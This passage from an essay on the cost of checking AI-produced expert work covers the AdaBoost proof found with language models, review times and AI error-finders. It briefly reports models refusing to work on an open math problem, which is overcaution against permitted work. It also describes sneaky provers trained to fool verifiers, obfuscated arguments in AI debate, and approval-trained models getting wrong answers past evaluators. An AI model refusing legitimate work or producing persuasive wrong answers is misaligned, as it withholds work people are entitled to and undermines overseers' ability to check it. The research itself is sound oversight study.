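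The same item also takes longer to check for someone who knows the subject less well. Celik and Al-Hashimi note that a claim an expert can assess in minutes may take a novice days, or a researcher from another field may be unable to assess it at all. Much of the extra time goes on learning the background, which the checker does only once, so the relative gap shrinks as the text gets longer. A specialist needs 10 hours for the 60 steps in the invented report. An outsider who first studies for 80 hours and then needs 20 minutes a step takes 100 hours, or 10 times as long. With 120 steps, the specialist takes 20 hours and the outsider 120, or 6 times as long.

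Poor writing makes an item harder for everyone to check. If the author leaves out the justification for a step, each checker has to work it out again. If a term has two possible meanings, the checker may have to test the step under both. Three such terms in one step give eight combinations, so a 10-minute step could take 80 minutes. A checker would normally ask the author which meaning was intended, but the person who submits an AI-written text may not know.

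### When more time stops helping

Suppose a report uses a statistical method that is valid only if the patients' outcomes are independent, but many of the patients caught the same infection on the same ward. A statistician would almost immediately ask whether the outcomes are independent. A reader who has never heard of this condition could reread the passage for a week without checking the step, because they would accept it whether or not the condition holds.

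Inglis and Alcock's experiment suggests that this happens in practice. The students did no better than chance on the flawed arguments, even though they could take as long as they liked, and they evidently thought they had done enough. Extra time might still have helped, since nobody made them spend longer.

An outsider can still make progress by learning the subject or asking a specialist. Both require time spent away from the text, and learning research mathematics takes years. The outsider can also check details that need no expertise, such as whether a cited paper exists.

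### The AdaBoost counterexample

A mathematical result from 2026 combined all these difficulties. AdaBoost is an algorithm that combines many weak classification rules into one accurate rule. It gives every training example a weight, then repeatedly picks the rule that does best on the current weights, raises the weights of the examples that rule got wrong, and lowers the rest. Researchers had shown that in small cases the weights settle into a repeating cycle, and in 2012 Cynthia Rudin, Robert Schapire and Ingrid Daubechies asked whether they always do.

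Wang (2026), in *Resolving AdaBoost Cycling with LLMs*, gives a counterexample with 2,500 training examples and eight rules. Each example has two halves, one from each of two small classification problems, A and B. Four rules use only the A half and four use only the B half, so each AdaBoost update selects a rule for only one of the problems.

Both problems move towards the same repeating pattern, but A moves faster. Each turn gives five updates to whichever problem is further from the pattern. A turn shrinks A's distance to about 31% of what it was, or B's to about 45%. Neither problem can fall far behind the other, so in the long run A must get about 40.26% of the turns.

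The weights never settle into a cycle. If they did, the turns would eventually repeat too, and A's share would be a fraction such as 2/5. Wang proves that A's share is irrational, which means no fraction of whole numbers can equal it.

Wang found the construction using two language models, over roughly two weeks and more than 100 queries. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro attempted proofs, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 criticised them and suggested directions, starting a fresh conversation each time. Both models sometimes refused to work on the problem because they recognised it as open. After several failed attempts to prove that AdaBoost always cycles, Claude proposed a counterexample in its fifth summary, made of two systems with different speeds, and Wang told GPT-5.4 Pro to pursue it.

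Checking the result took over a month. Wang mainly blames gaps and ambiguities in how the models presented it, and adds that the argument was long, intricate and closely tied to a computer program. The proof relies on sixteen finite statements that a program checks with exact arithmetic, and on written arguments that connect them to the conclusion. Running AdaBoost on the 2,500 examples would not have been enough, because a simulation that shows no cycle after a million rounds can't rule out one that starts later.

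A second program repeats some of these checks with different software. Both programs follow the same specification and share some code, so a mistake in the specification would affect both. Someone still has to compare each statement the program checks with the step of the proof that uses it.

Wang also reconstructed how long GPT-5.4 Pro spent on each part of the work from 46 saved conversations.

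| Activity | Prompts | Total response time | Average response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploration and failed attempts | 45 | 18.9 hours | 26 minutes |
| Construction and refinement | 67 | 32.7 hours | 30 minutes |
| Verification | 21 | 12.5 hours | 36 minutes |
| All | 133 | 64.1 hours | 29 minutes |

Verification took about a fifth of the model's time, but the table leaves out Claude and the human work, where most of the checking happened. Asking the models to criticise the solution reduced false claims of success, but human experts still found gaps that the models had missed. The two weeks and the month are calendar times, not hours of work, so they can't be used to calculate a checking ratio.

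After submitting the paper, Wang used GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra to simplify it. The original version needed 10^30 training examples to start from equal weights, and the new one needs 2,500. The new proof also has half as many regions to check. The answer to the 2012 question did not change, so some of the original difficulty came from how the models had built and written the argument. Wang does not report how long the simpler version took to check.

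Even so, Wang judges that checking the proof was far less work than finding it without the models would have been, because the question had been open for nearly 15 years. That is reasonable, but nobody recorded how many people tried the problem or for how long, so the time it stayed open doesn't measure how much work went into it.

### Reviewing professional work

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) compared how long it takes to do and to review a wider range of work. Its tasks came from 44 occupations and included legal documents, spreadsheets and slide decks. For 220 of these tasks, a professional took 404 minutes on average to do the work, and an expert took 109 minutes to review a model's version, or 27% as long.

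"Review" here meant grading. Experts in the occupation received the request, any reference files and two or more pieces of work, which they ranked without being told which came from a model. They took an average of 109 minutes to grade a task for the first time, according to monitoring software. They did not have to check every figure and source, and two graders agreed on their verdicts only 71% of the time. The 404 minutes are professionals' own estimates, which other experts reviewed.

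Patwardhan and colleagues used these times to estimate whether trying a model first would save time. In their scenario, an expert reviews the model's work and redoes the task if it is worse than a human's:

Expected time = model's time + review time + (1 − win rate) × time to do the task

The win rate is how often graders preferred the model's version. GPT-5 won 39% of the time and took about 4.5 minutes. Checking its output takes 109 minutes and doing the work without a model takes 404, so the expected time is 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes, which is 1.12 times as fast as working without a model. GPT-4o won only 12.5% of the time, so using it would be slower than not using a model.

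If we ignore the few minutes the model takes, trying it first saves time only if its win rate is above 109/404, or 27%. If a full check took 300 minutes instead, the win rate would have to be above 74%. Even a model that won every time would make the work only about 3.6 times as fast if each task still needed a 109-minute review. The formula also assumes that the reviewer always recognises bad work, and it leaves out the harm from serious mistakes. Other experts rated the tasks GPT-5 had lost and judged that about 3% of the results would be catastrophic if used in real life.

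The later figures come from surveys, and Accounting Today's *Time saved by AI partially canceled out by time spent checking AI* reports several from 2026. In a poll by the accounting-software company Sage, 48% of finance professionals said they spent at least 15 hours a week on verification. The document-software company Foxit found that executives thought AI saved them 4 hours 36 minutes a week and that they spent 4 hours 20 minutes checking its output. Other users reported saving 3 hours 36 minutes and spending 3 hours 50 minutes on checking.

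These companies sell business software, and the hours are people's own estimates. The polls also don't show how much of the output anyone checked or how many errors they found. They are weak evidence about how long checking takes, but they suggest that many users find it a burden.

### Whether checking is easier than producing

Jason Wei (2025), in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, argues that many tasks are much easier to verify than to do. Solving a sudoku means trying many possibilities, but checking a finished one only means looking at 27 rows, columns and boxes. Building a website like Instagram takes a team of engineers years, but anyone can quickly see whether it works. Cook (2024), in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, gives a more extreme example. Finding the factors of the product of two 1,000-digit primes is practically impossible, but checking them takes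 a split second.

Wei concluded that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train an AI system to do it. He expected AI to solve every task that is both possible to solve and easy to verify. He counted a task as easy to verify if it has an objectively right answer and if checks are quick, can run on many answers at once, closely track quality and can rank answers by quality.

Wei noted that checking is not always easier. Verifying every fact in an essay can take longer than writing it, and testing a scientific hypothesis can take years. He also noted that people can make a task easier to verify by preparing materials in advance, such as an answer key or a set of software tests.

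Some AI safety researchers reject the claim that checking work is generally easier than producing it. They argue that this intuition comes from P versus NP, a question in computer science, and doesn't apply to most real tasks.

A problem is in the class NP if a computer can check a proposed solution quickly, meaning in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. It is in P if a computer can also find the answer that quickly. Most computer scientists believe that P and NP are different, though nobody has proved it. If they are right, some problems have solutions that are quick to check but not quick to find.

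This conjecture is only about problems that have a quick check, so it does not show that an expert report has one. It also concerns how worst-case computing time grows with the size of a problem, not how many hours a person needs to follow forty pages of prose. Even for problems in NP, only a "yes" answer may be easy to check. A finished sudoku proves that the puzzle has a solution, but nobody knows a general way to give a short proof that a large puzzle has none.

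Producing something can be easier than checking it. It is easy to write a computer program that eventually stops, such as a single line that prints a word, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can decide whether any given program will stop. Similarly, a programmer can keep to methods they understand, but a customer who receives the code has to work out whatever the programmer did. A customer who clicks through a website can see that its pages load but not whether it keeps passwords safe, and may not know to ask.

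The usual reply is that a checker can reject any program that is hard to judge and ask for a clearer version. This is a good reply if the checker can recognise what they don't understand and has the power to refuse. It is less useful for a court or journal that has to respond to whatever arrives, and it doesn't help with flaws the checker doesn't notice.

The AdaBoost case partly supports both sides. If Wang is right about how hard the proof would have been to find unaided, checking it was easier than producing it for people working alone. But once models produced the proof, checking it took longer than producing it. The result has an objectively right answer but can't be checked quickly, so it meets one of Wei's conditions and fails another.

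Asking for a clearer version also worked, but GPT-5.4 Pro spent much of its 32.7 hours of construction and refinement turning the first candidate into a statement that a program could check. Whether checking is easier than producing therefore depends on who produces the work and how much effort they put into making it checkable.

### Training models to write checkable solutions

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, trained a model from the GPT-4 family on grade-school mathematics problems, rewarding it only for correct answers. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions grew longer, solved each problem in several ways and eventually became largely unintelligible. As this training went on, people who had 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate.

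The researchers then tried rewarding solutions that a much smaller model, the verifier, could judge correctly. The training repeated two stages:

1. The verifier learns to distinguish correct solutions from incorrect ones.
2. The larger model learns to play two roles. In the helpful role, it earns a reward for correct solutions that convince the verifier. In the "sneaky" role, it earns one for incorrect solutions that do.

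The sneaky solutions go into the verifier's next round of training, which makes the verifier harder to fool. After several rounds, the model was much more accurate than before, and people could judge its helpful solutions about as well as the solutions it wrote before the training. The model was still less accurate than the one trained only for correctness, a loss Kirchner and colleagues call the legibility tax. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put the two accuracies at about 60% and 80%.

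The experiment used easy problems with known answers, and it measured how well people could judge solutions within a 45-second limit rather than how long a full check takes. Solutions that are easier to judge quickly probably also take less time to check in full, but the study did not test this.

Kirchner and colleagues suggested that a second model could rewrite the first model's solutions, and Kim and Lee tried this. They trained one model, the solver, only for correctness, then trained another to translate its solutions into a checkable form without changing the answers. On grade-school problems, the solver was 57.0% accurate and the translated version 56.9%. Their version of Kirchner and colleagues' 2024 method reached 22.3%.

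These were small, old models, and Kim and Lee think the 2024 method may also have done badly because its model had no room to reason before writing its proof. They did not test whether people found the translations easier to check, though they noticed that the solutions became shorter and more structured. The solver's answer was wrong 43% of the time, and the translator has to keep it even then. Training penalises the translator for convincing the verifier in those cases, so that it doesn't learn to make wrong answers persuasive. The loss of accuracy may therefore be avoidable, but nobody has yet shown this for expert-level text or with human readers.

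### The supply of qualified checkers

Even a clear text needs somebody who can judge it. The economists Christian Catalini, Xiang Hui and Jane Wu argue in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* that people's capacity to verify work is becoming the main limit on what AI is worth. As Murray summarises their argument in *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify its outputs*, AI makes work cheap to produce, but people's time and experience limit how much of it they can verify. Companies under competitive pressure may then use the output unchecked.

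They also think that AI may shrink the supply of checkers. People learn to judge work by doing it, often in junior jobs, and AI is taking over some of those jobs. Catalini calls this the "missing junior loop". As an early sign, the paper cites research that found that employment fell about 16% among younger workers in occupations exposed to AI. This evidence is limited, because the fall has several possible causes and doesn't directly measure how many people can check expert work.

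Suppose a field has 50 specialists who can each spare 100 hours a year for checking. Their 5,000 hours are enough to check 125 reports like the invented one, at 40 hours each. If AI raises the number of reports to 500 a year, the specialists can spend only 10 hours on each. Recruiting outsiders helps less than adding the same number of specialists, because outsiders need longer per report and may never notice some of the flaws.

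AI can also help with checking. In the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, the AI safety researcher Jan Leike argues that judging whether a possible bug is real is much easier than finding it. If a model that pointed out possible errors halved the checking time, the 50 specialists could check 250 reports a year instead of 125.

Catalini and co-authors call using AI to check AI a "tempting shortcut", because two systems that share the same assumptions can make the same mistakes. The warning is fair but doesn't fully answer Leike, who has a person judge each error the model reports. His argument is weaker when the model reports nothing. A person can quickly confirm an error that the model points out, but a list of errors doesn't show that the rest of the text is sound. After several models had reviewed the AdaBoost proof, human experts found gaps that they had to search for themselves.

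## How much a limited review can find

Checking every item in the invented expert report takes about 40 hours. Few reviewers can spend that long on one text, so most check only some of the items. Their chance of finding a flaw depends on how many items they check, how well they check them and how they choose them.

### Checking steps at random

For any one flaw, the calculation is:

Chance of finding the flaw = coverage × detection rate

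Suppose one of the report's 60 steps is flawed, and the conclusion fails because of it. A reviewer with 1 hour 40 minutes can check ten steps. If the reviewer picks them at random, the chance of checking the flawed one is 10 in 60, or 17%. If the reviewer notices only one in three flaws in the steps they check, the chance of finding this one is just under 6%.

A random sample of steps is more likely to include a flawed one when there are more flaws. If six of the 60 steps are flawed, the chance that the first step picked is sound is 54/60, the chance that the next is also sound is 53/59, and so on. Multiplying ten such fractions gives a 32% chance that all ten steps are sound, and so a 68% chance that at least one is flawed.

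| Steps checked | Time | Chance of reaching a single flaw | Chance of finding it, if the reviewer notices one in three | Chance of reaching at least one of six flaws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 hour 40 minutes | 17% | 6% | 68% |
| 20 | 3 hours 20 minutes | 33% | 11% | 92% |
| 30 | 5 hours | 50% | 17% | 99% |
| 57 | 9 hours 30 minutes | 95% | 32% | 100% |
| 60 | 10 hours | 100% | 33% | 100% |

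A random sample is a good way to estimate how common errors are. If 15 of an argument's 60 steps were flawed, ten random steps would include at least one of them 96% of the time. A reviewer who checks ten steps carefully and finds nothing wrong can be fairly sure that fewer than a quarter of the steps are flawed. That is useful for a batch of invoices, where a few errors do little harm. But a sample can rarely show that an argument is sound when one error would invalidate it, because the reviewer would have to check 57 of the 60 steps to have a 95% chance of checking a single flawed step. Sampling works better for rejecting a text, since a reviewer who finds three wrong steps among the ten can send it back without checking the other 50.

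By the same formula, a reviewer who checks ten steps and notices a third of the flaws in them is as likely to find a flaw as one who checks five steps and notices two thirds. Spending twice as long on each step, and so checking half as many, therefore helps only if it more than doubles the detection rate.

### Choosing what to check

A reviewer can do better than random sampling by working backwards from the conclusion and checking only the steps it needs. The invented report's overall conclusion depends on all 60 steps, but a reader may care about only one of its recommendations. If that recommendation depends on 20 steps and one has a fatal flaw, checking ten of the 20 will include the flawed step half the time, compared with 17% of the time for ten steps sampled from all 60. Identifying those 20 steps takes time, unless the author has supplied something like Ma's blueprint.

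The reviewer can also start with the riskiest steps. These are likely to include steps with no stated reason, steps that several lines of argument share, and steps where the author moves from a narrow finding to a broad claim. If an experienced reviewer can pick out 15 steps that together have a 60% chance of containing the flaw, checking ten of them gives a 40% chance of reaching it.

About 8% of citations in medical journals contain a major error, and checking that a source exists and says what the text claims takes about 10 minutes. A reviewer who only checks citations should therefore find a major error roughly every two hours. Assuming 1% of reasoning steps are flawed, finding one at 10 minutes a step would take nearly 17 hours. Checking citations finds errors faster, though a flawed step is probably more likely to be fatal.

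Reviewers can misjudge which steps are risky, as Lamport's topology proof and the trivial errors in AI-written proofs show. An author who knows what reviewers look at can also hide a weak step somewhere else. A sensible compromise is to spend most of the time on the steps that seem risky and check a few others at random, so that nobody can predict which ones will be checked.

None of these methods helps much with conflicts between passages. *Beyond Imitation* (2026), a paper on AI-assisted peer review, notes that finding a substantive error often requires comparing assumptions, claims and evidence across a whole manuscript.

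### How long reviewers spend

Journal reviewers are typically unpaid, and Drozdz and Ladomery (2024), in *The Peer Review Process*, report that 10% of reviewers write half of all reviews. In an international survey that Mark Ware published in 2008 for the Publishing Research Consortium, a publishers' group, the median reviewer reported spending about five hours on a review. Medical reviewers may be quicker. Bruce, Chauvin and colleagues (2016), in *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, report that the two groups in a trial at the *BMJ* averaged about 109 and 117 minutes. All these times are the reviewers' own estimates.

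In five hours, a reviewer can read the invented report once, which takes 42 minutes, and then check about 17 of its 160 items (11%) at the average of 15 minutes each. A reviewer who stops after 117 minutes has time to check five items (3%).

It is not entirely clear whether reviewers who take longer find more errors. In *Training and Experience of Peer Reviewers*, a letter to a medical journal, Kulstad (2007) responded to a study that had found no easily identifiable training or experience that predicted how good a reviewer was. He pointed out that the study had not considered how long reviewers spent, and suggested comparing those who spent more than four hours on a review with those who spent less.

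### Errors planted in medical papers

Medical editors have measured how many errors reviewers find. In the 1990s, Fiona Godlee of the *BMJ* and two colleagues inserted eight errors into a paper that the journal was about to publish and sent it to 420 potential reviewers. They mainly wanted to test whether reviews improved when reviewers didn't know who the authors were, or had to sign their reports. Richard Smith, the journal's editor, described the results in *Peer review* (1997). The 221 reviewers who replied found a median of two errors. None found more than five, and 16% found none.

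Schroter, Black and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of training on quality of peer review*, ran a larger trial with about 600 *BMJ* reviewers. They took three published reports of randomised trials, removed the authors' names and put nine major and five minor errors into each. The reviewers received the papers one at a time, several months apart, and knew they were in a study. *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) reports that they found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or about 30%. They did worse on the five minor errors, finding an average of between 0.85 and 1.09 per paper, according to Houghton (2022) in *Keep calm and carry on*.

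These counts may understate what reviewers noticed, because a reviewer who has found enough to reject a paper has little reason to keep looking. Trisha Greenhalgh, a professor of primary care at Oxford, reviewed the paper with eight errors. In a letter to *Times Higher Education*, she recalled telling the *BMJ* that the paper had several fatal flaws and listing three. She offered a more thorough review if the editors wanted one, but they never asked for it. She objected that the journal treated reviewing as spotting errors, when it also requires interpretation and judgement.

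Stopping early is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Schroter and colleagues found that reviewers who did not recommend rejection, and so had no such reason to stop, reported fewer errors than those who recommended it. Reviewers most often caught biased randomisation, in which someone can influence which patients get which treatment. Over 60% of the reviewers who recommended rejecting a paper mentioned it, compared with fewer than 40% of the others. About a quarter of the reviewers without training did not recommend rejecting the second paper, despite its nine major errors.

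Other features of the trial could have pushed the result either way. Reviewers may have tried less hard because the task was artificial, or harder because they knew someone was watching. Some discovered that the papers came from published articles. A few of them assumed the papers must be good, while others realised that somebody had tampered with them and checked more carefully.

The reviewers probably spent about two hours on each paper, and the 30% of flaws they found is far more than random checking would achieve. A reviewer who checked five random items in the invented report would find only 3% of its flaws, even with a perfect detection rate. The trial reviewers probably did better because they were experienced, knew which parts of a trial tend to go wrong, and could judge a description of the randomisation as soon as they read it. The papers were also probably shorter than the invented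 report. This is good evidence that choosing what to check finds more flaws than random sampling, at least for familiar faults that are visible in the text. Reading the text would not reveal an invented patient or a formula with the wrong row range.

Journals usually use more than one reviewer. If three reviewers each had a 30% chance of noticing an error, and their misses were independent, at least one would notice it 66% of the time. The true figure is probably lower, as it was for Panko's groups of spreadsheet inspectors.

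Results are similar for real papers, in which no errors were planted. *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* cites a study in which reviewers identified only a fifth of the reporting deficiencies in a set of randomised trials.

### Training, checklists and specialists

In their 2004 trial, Schroter and colleagues tested whether training helps reviewers find errors. After the first paper, one group of reviewers attended a full-day workshop, another received a package to study at home, and a control group received neither. On the second paper, the home-study group found 3.14 major errors, the workshop group 2.96, and the control group 2.13. About six months later, the differences had shrunk and were no longer statistically significant. Training did not change how long reviewers spent on a paper.

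Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, combined ten studies and concluded that training may slightly improve reviewers' ability to detect errors. *Mentored peer review of standardized manuscripts as a teaching tool for residents* (Wong, Strowd and colleagues, 2017) tested individual mentoring. It gave 78 junior neurologists a series of papers with ten planted errors each, and assigned mentors to half of the neurologists. The mentored group felt they understood research methods better, but their reviews were no better than the others'. Many participants dropped out, so the study could have missed a small benefit.

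Checklists have also been disappointing, at least when editors just hand them to reviewers. Bruce and colleagues pooled randomised trials of ways to improve peer review and found that checklists did not improve the final manuscript. Cochrane reports that emails reminding reviewers to use a checklist probably make little or no difference to how completely authors report their studies.

Adding a person with a specific job gave more encouraging results. In the trials that Bruce and colleagues pooled, adding a statistical reviewer improved the final manuscript by just over half a standard deviation, a moderate effect based on only two trials at one Spanish medical journal. At *BMJ Open*, a researcher who knew the CONSORT checklist well, which lists what a report of a randomised trial should include, checked each manuscript for specific items and asked the authors to supply what was missing. According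 to *Effect of an editorial intervention to improve the completeness of reporting*, six of the nine manuscripts checked this way ended with a full score. Only one manuscript in the control group did, and it already had a full score at the start.

Checking every item on a fixed list took a researcher 87 minutes per paper on average, about as long as some entire reviews. But the list covers whether a report describes its methods. A paper can describe a bad method completely, so a full score does not show that the trial was sound.

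### AI systems as error-finders

An AI system can go through a whole paper in minutes, so it could increase coverage without using a specialist's time. Researchers measure such systems by recall, the share of known errors that a system finds, and precision, the share of its reported errors that are real.

*When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son, Hong and colleagues, 2025) introduced SPOT, a benchmark of 83 papers containing 91 errors that the papers' authors had acknowledged and that were serious enough to lead to a correction or retraction. The best model, OpenAI's o3, had a recall of 21.1% and a precision of 6.1%. For each known error it found, it reported about 15 others that were not among the 91. If a person needed 10 minutes to dismiss each of those, finding one real error would take about two and a half hours. Son and colleagues counted every unlisted error as a false alarm, which could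 understate precision, though their case studies suggested that genuine unlisted errors were very unlikely.

A single run of o3 found 18.4% of the errors, and four runs together found 37.8%. If the runs had missed errors independently, four of them would have found about 56%, so some errors were consistently hard for o3. The type of error also mattered, as o3 found 62.6% of faulty equations and proofs in four attempts but no duplicated figures.

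Results from 2026 are much better, although the tests differ.

| Test | Errors | Best result | Weakest result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Son and colleagues, ten fields | 91 real | 21% | 0.4% |
| Google, mathematics and computer science | 29 real | 90% | Over 50% |
| Litvak, psychology | 100 planted | 71% | 30% |
| Zubeldia and colleagues, astrophysics | 177 planted | 71% | 2% or less |
| Zubeldia and colleagues, machine learning | 180 planted | 81% | 2% |

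*Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (2026) reports results on the 29 equation and proof errors in SPOT's mathematics and computer-science papers. A single request to Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro model found more than half of them, and the full tool found 26. Google was testing its own product, and it selected the type of error that models handle best. The papers and their corrections or retractions were also public, so some may have been in newer models' training data.

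In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 new errors in ten psychology papers. The best system caught 71 of them, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven that every system missed were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from a paper, so software evidently has trouble detecting omissions. Litvak did not measure false alarms.

*Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve AI systems on 30 recent preprints with 357 planted errors, ranging from a flipped sign in a minor term to an abstract that contradicted the paper. The team's own system, SKEPTHICAL, opens cited papers, runs code to check numbers and uses algebra software to check equations. It caught the most errors in astrophysics (70.6%), while GPT-5.5 with detailed instructions caught the most in machine learning (81.1%). On copies without planted errors,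 most systems had a false-positive rate below 10%, and objections to the mathematics were the main source of false alarms. AI models planted the errors and judged whether the reviews had caught them, so the results also depend on those models' judgement.

The choice of model mattered most. Given the same one-sentence request to write a referee report, GPT-5.5 found 60.5% of the astrophysics errors and Gemini 3.1 Pro found 11.9%. Citation errors were the hardest to find. In astrophysics, SKEPTHICAL found 46.7% of them, and no other system found more than 26.7%. In machine learning, three other systems found between 57.8% and 60%, apparently because the models had learned that literature in training.

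Models also apply different standards. *Variability among large language models in assessing CONSORT compliance* (Tsybulnik, Gillette and Heston, 2026) compared how three models scored the same 20 published trials against the CONSORT checklist. The average scores were 80.8%, 64.4% and 54.7%. No human expert scored the trials, so the study can't show which model was most accurate.

Some models report errors in nearly every paper, so their warnings give an editor little help in deciding which papers to check. In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (2026), researchers gave three freely available models the full texts of articles from eight journals and asked whether each contained clear errors. One model answered yes for almost every article, and another for over 90% of the articles in six of the journals.

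Even a good system is limited by the material it receives. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) describes an audit that tried to distinguish sound AI-produced research from research with hidden flaws in its method. With only the manuscript, the verdicts were right 53.7% of the time, little better than guessing on an evenly balanced set. Access to the files from the research process raised accuracy to 81.5%.

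### Checking the reviews

Reviewers also make mistakes. One criticised a paper for testing its method only on Gopher, a language model that outsiders could not use, although the paper also reported results with a publicly available model. *PremiseCheck* (Song, Yan and colleagues, 2026) collected 9,267 comments from human and AI reviews of 217 papers, and experts judged whether each comment was accurate about the paper. Factual errors appeared in 4.8% of the comments on language-technology papers and 2.5% of those on natural-science papers. These figures exclude bad judgements, such as treating a trivial problem as serious.

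Checking a comment with a leading language model is slow and expensive because the model has to read the whole paper each time. Song and colleagues instead have a language model first rewrite the comment, without seeing the paper, as up to six plain statements. The comment about Gopher would become something like "the paper tests the method on no other model". A much cheaper model then estimates how likely each statement is to be true according to the paper, and the comment gets the score of its least likely statement.

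PremiseCheck was about as accurate as having GPT-5.5 do everything, at about half the cost, but neither method was very accurate. Across the three fields, GPT-5.5 gave a wrong comment a lower score than a correct one 63% to 68% of the time, and PremiseCheck did so 63% to 69% of the time, where guessing would achieve 50%. This accuracy may be enough to choose which comments an editor should look at first, but it is too low to reject a comment automatically.

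### Proofs that a few random checks can test

Some proofs can be checked by reading only a tiny random sample. The PCP ("probabilistically checkable proof") theorem, which Sanjeev Arora and several other computer scientists proved in 1992, applies to the class NP, where a computer can check a proposed solution quickly. Anyone who has such a solution can rewrite it in a special, longer form. A checker then reads a few randomly chosen bits of the rewritten proof, and the number of bits does not grow with the proof's length. If the proof is correct, the checker always accepts it. If the claim is false, the checker rejects at least half the time, whatever the proof contains. As with Freivalds's check on matrices, twenty rounds leave at most a one in a million chance of accepting a false claim.

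This works because the rewriting spreads every error across the whole proof. For example, a 60-bit message can be encoded by listing, for every possible group of its bits, whether their sum is odd or even. Changing one bit of the message changes the entry for every group that contains it, which is half of all the groups. Someone who compares one random entry in the original and changed lists therefore has a 50% chance of noticing a change that would be hard to find in the message itself. Freivalds's check uses the same effect, since its random column adds up a random group of entries. The full list for 60 bits would have more than a billion billion entries, so practical constructions use shorter codes.

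In ordinary prose, an error can be confined to one step. In the argument about primes, the false step 4 could be replaced by a true statement without changing a word of steps 1, 2, 3 or 5, so a reviewer who checks only those will find nothing wrong. Nobody can simply rewrite an expert report in the special form, because the method needs exact rules for what counts as a correct step, and no such rule settles whether what worked in one hospital will work in another. If an argument is precise enough for such rules, a computer can usually check all of it anyway.

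Another idea is to let an opponent choose what to check. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed this in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Two AI systems argue for opposite answers in front of a human judge. Suppose one defends the invented report and the other disputes step 37. The defender splits that step into five smaller ones, the opponent disputes one of those, and they continue until they disagree about something the judge can settle in a few minutes. The judge checks only the point that a motivated opponent considers weakest. In theory, a debate between perfect players could let a judge who can make only quick checks settle some questions that are probably outside NP.

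Debate depends on an opponent who can find the flaw. Beth Barnes and Christiano described the main difficulty in 2020 and called it the problem of obfuscated arguments. A dishonest debater can make a long argument for a false conclusion in which neither side can find the mistake. The honest debater may be sure the conclusion is wrong and still not know which of 600 steps to dispute. If the honest debater has to guess, the judge has a 1 in 600 chance of seeing the flawed step, the same as from checking one step at random.

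## When a limited review adds confidence without adding checking

A reviewer who checks ten of an argument's 60 steps and finds no errors has learned a little about the argument. But the reviewer, or somebody relying on the review, may then believe the text far more strongly than ten checks justify. This can be worse than having no review, because people who trust a text stop looking for errors in it.

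### What a pass is worth

Suppose 70% of the reports an office receives are sound, and a manager gives each one a short review that passes 95% of sound reports and 85% of flawed ones. Of 1,000 reports, 665 of the 700 sound ones pass, and so do 255 of the 300 flawed ones. Of the 920 that pass, 665, or 72%, are sound. A pass should therefore raise the manager's belief that a report is sound from 70% to 72%.

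The likelihood ratio of a pass is how much more often sound texts pass than flawed ones, which here is 0.95 / 0.85, or 1.12. It determines how far a pass should move anyone's belief:

Odds after a pass = odds before × likelihood ratio of a pass

A belief of 70% means odds of 7 to 3, or 2.33. Multiplying by a ratio of 1.12 gives odds of 2.61, or a probability of 72%. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

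A review adds unjustified confidence when belief rises by more than this ratio supports. If the manager comes away 95% sure, the review justifies only about 2 points of the 25-point increase. At that confidence, the manager would expect about 46 flawed reports among the 920 that passed, but there are 255. Being 95% sure would require a ratio of about 8, which means stopping 88% of flawed reports instead of 15%.

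The next table shows the effect of better reviews, assuming they never reject a sound text.

| Share of flawed texts the review stops | Likelihood ratio of a pass | Belief after a pass, starting from 70% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 70% |
| 11% | 1.12 | 72% |
| 30% | 1.43 | 77% |
| 50% | 2 | 82% |
| 90% | 10 | 96% |

The 11% row fits a reviewer looking for a single flaw who spends five hours on the invented expert report and checks 17 of its 160 items perfectly. The 30% row roughly matches the share of major planted errors that the *BMJ*'s reviewers found.

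Each repeat of a weak review helps only a little. If the manager's short review had a ratio of 1.12 each time, and each reviewer missed flaws independently, it would take 19 passes in a row to justify 95% confidence. It would take more if the reviewers tended to miss the same flaws.

A strict review isn't necessarily informative. If a journal rejects 90% of sound manuscripts and 90% of flawed ones for lack of novelty, the ratio of their acceptance rates is 1, so acceptance is no evidence that a manuscript is sound.

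### Taking an easy read for a true one

People tend to believe statements that are easy to take in. In *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, Reber and Schwarz (1999) showed people statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" in colours that were easier or harder to read against the background. People judged the easily legible statements true more often than chance would predict, while their judgments of the less legible ones were at chance.

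Repetition has a similar effect. In *Knowledge Does Not Protect Against Illusory Truth*, Fazio, Brashier and colleagues (2015) found that people rated false statements, such as that a sari is the short pleated skirt Scots wear, as truer when they had seen them before, even when they knew the right answer. An expert report usually states its main claim in the summary, body and conclusion, so a reader may become more confident in the claim without having checked it.

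If careful authors write more clearly than careless ones, clear writing is evidence that a text is sound, and a reader is right to trust it a little more. But a language model can write equally smooth prose around a good argument and a bad one, so the smoothness of its prose has a likelihood ratio close to 1, though it may raise the reader's trust just as much. Wen, Zhong and colleagues reported in 2024 that evaluators with limited time approved more wrong answers from models trained on human approval than from models without that training.

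Making texts harder to read does not seem to solve the problem. In a small experiment in 2007, Adam Alter and colleagues gave Princeton students a short test of trick questions, and those who got it in a hard-to-read font made fewer mistakes. Meyer, Frederick and colleagues (2015), in *Disfluent Fonts Don't Help People Solve Math Problems*, combined that experiment with later ones, over 7,000 people in all, and found no benefit.

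### More detail, more confidence

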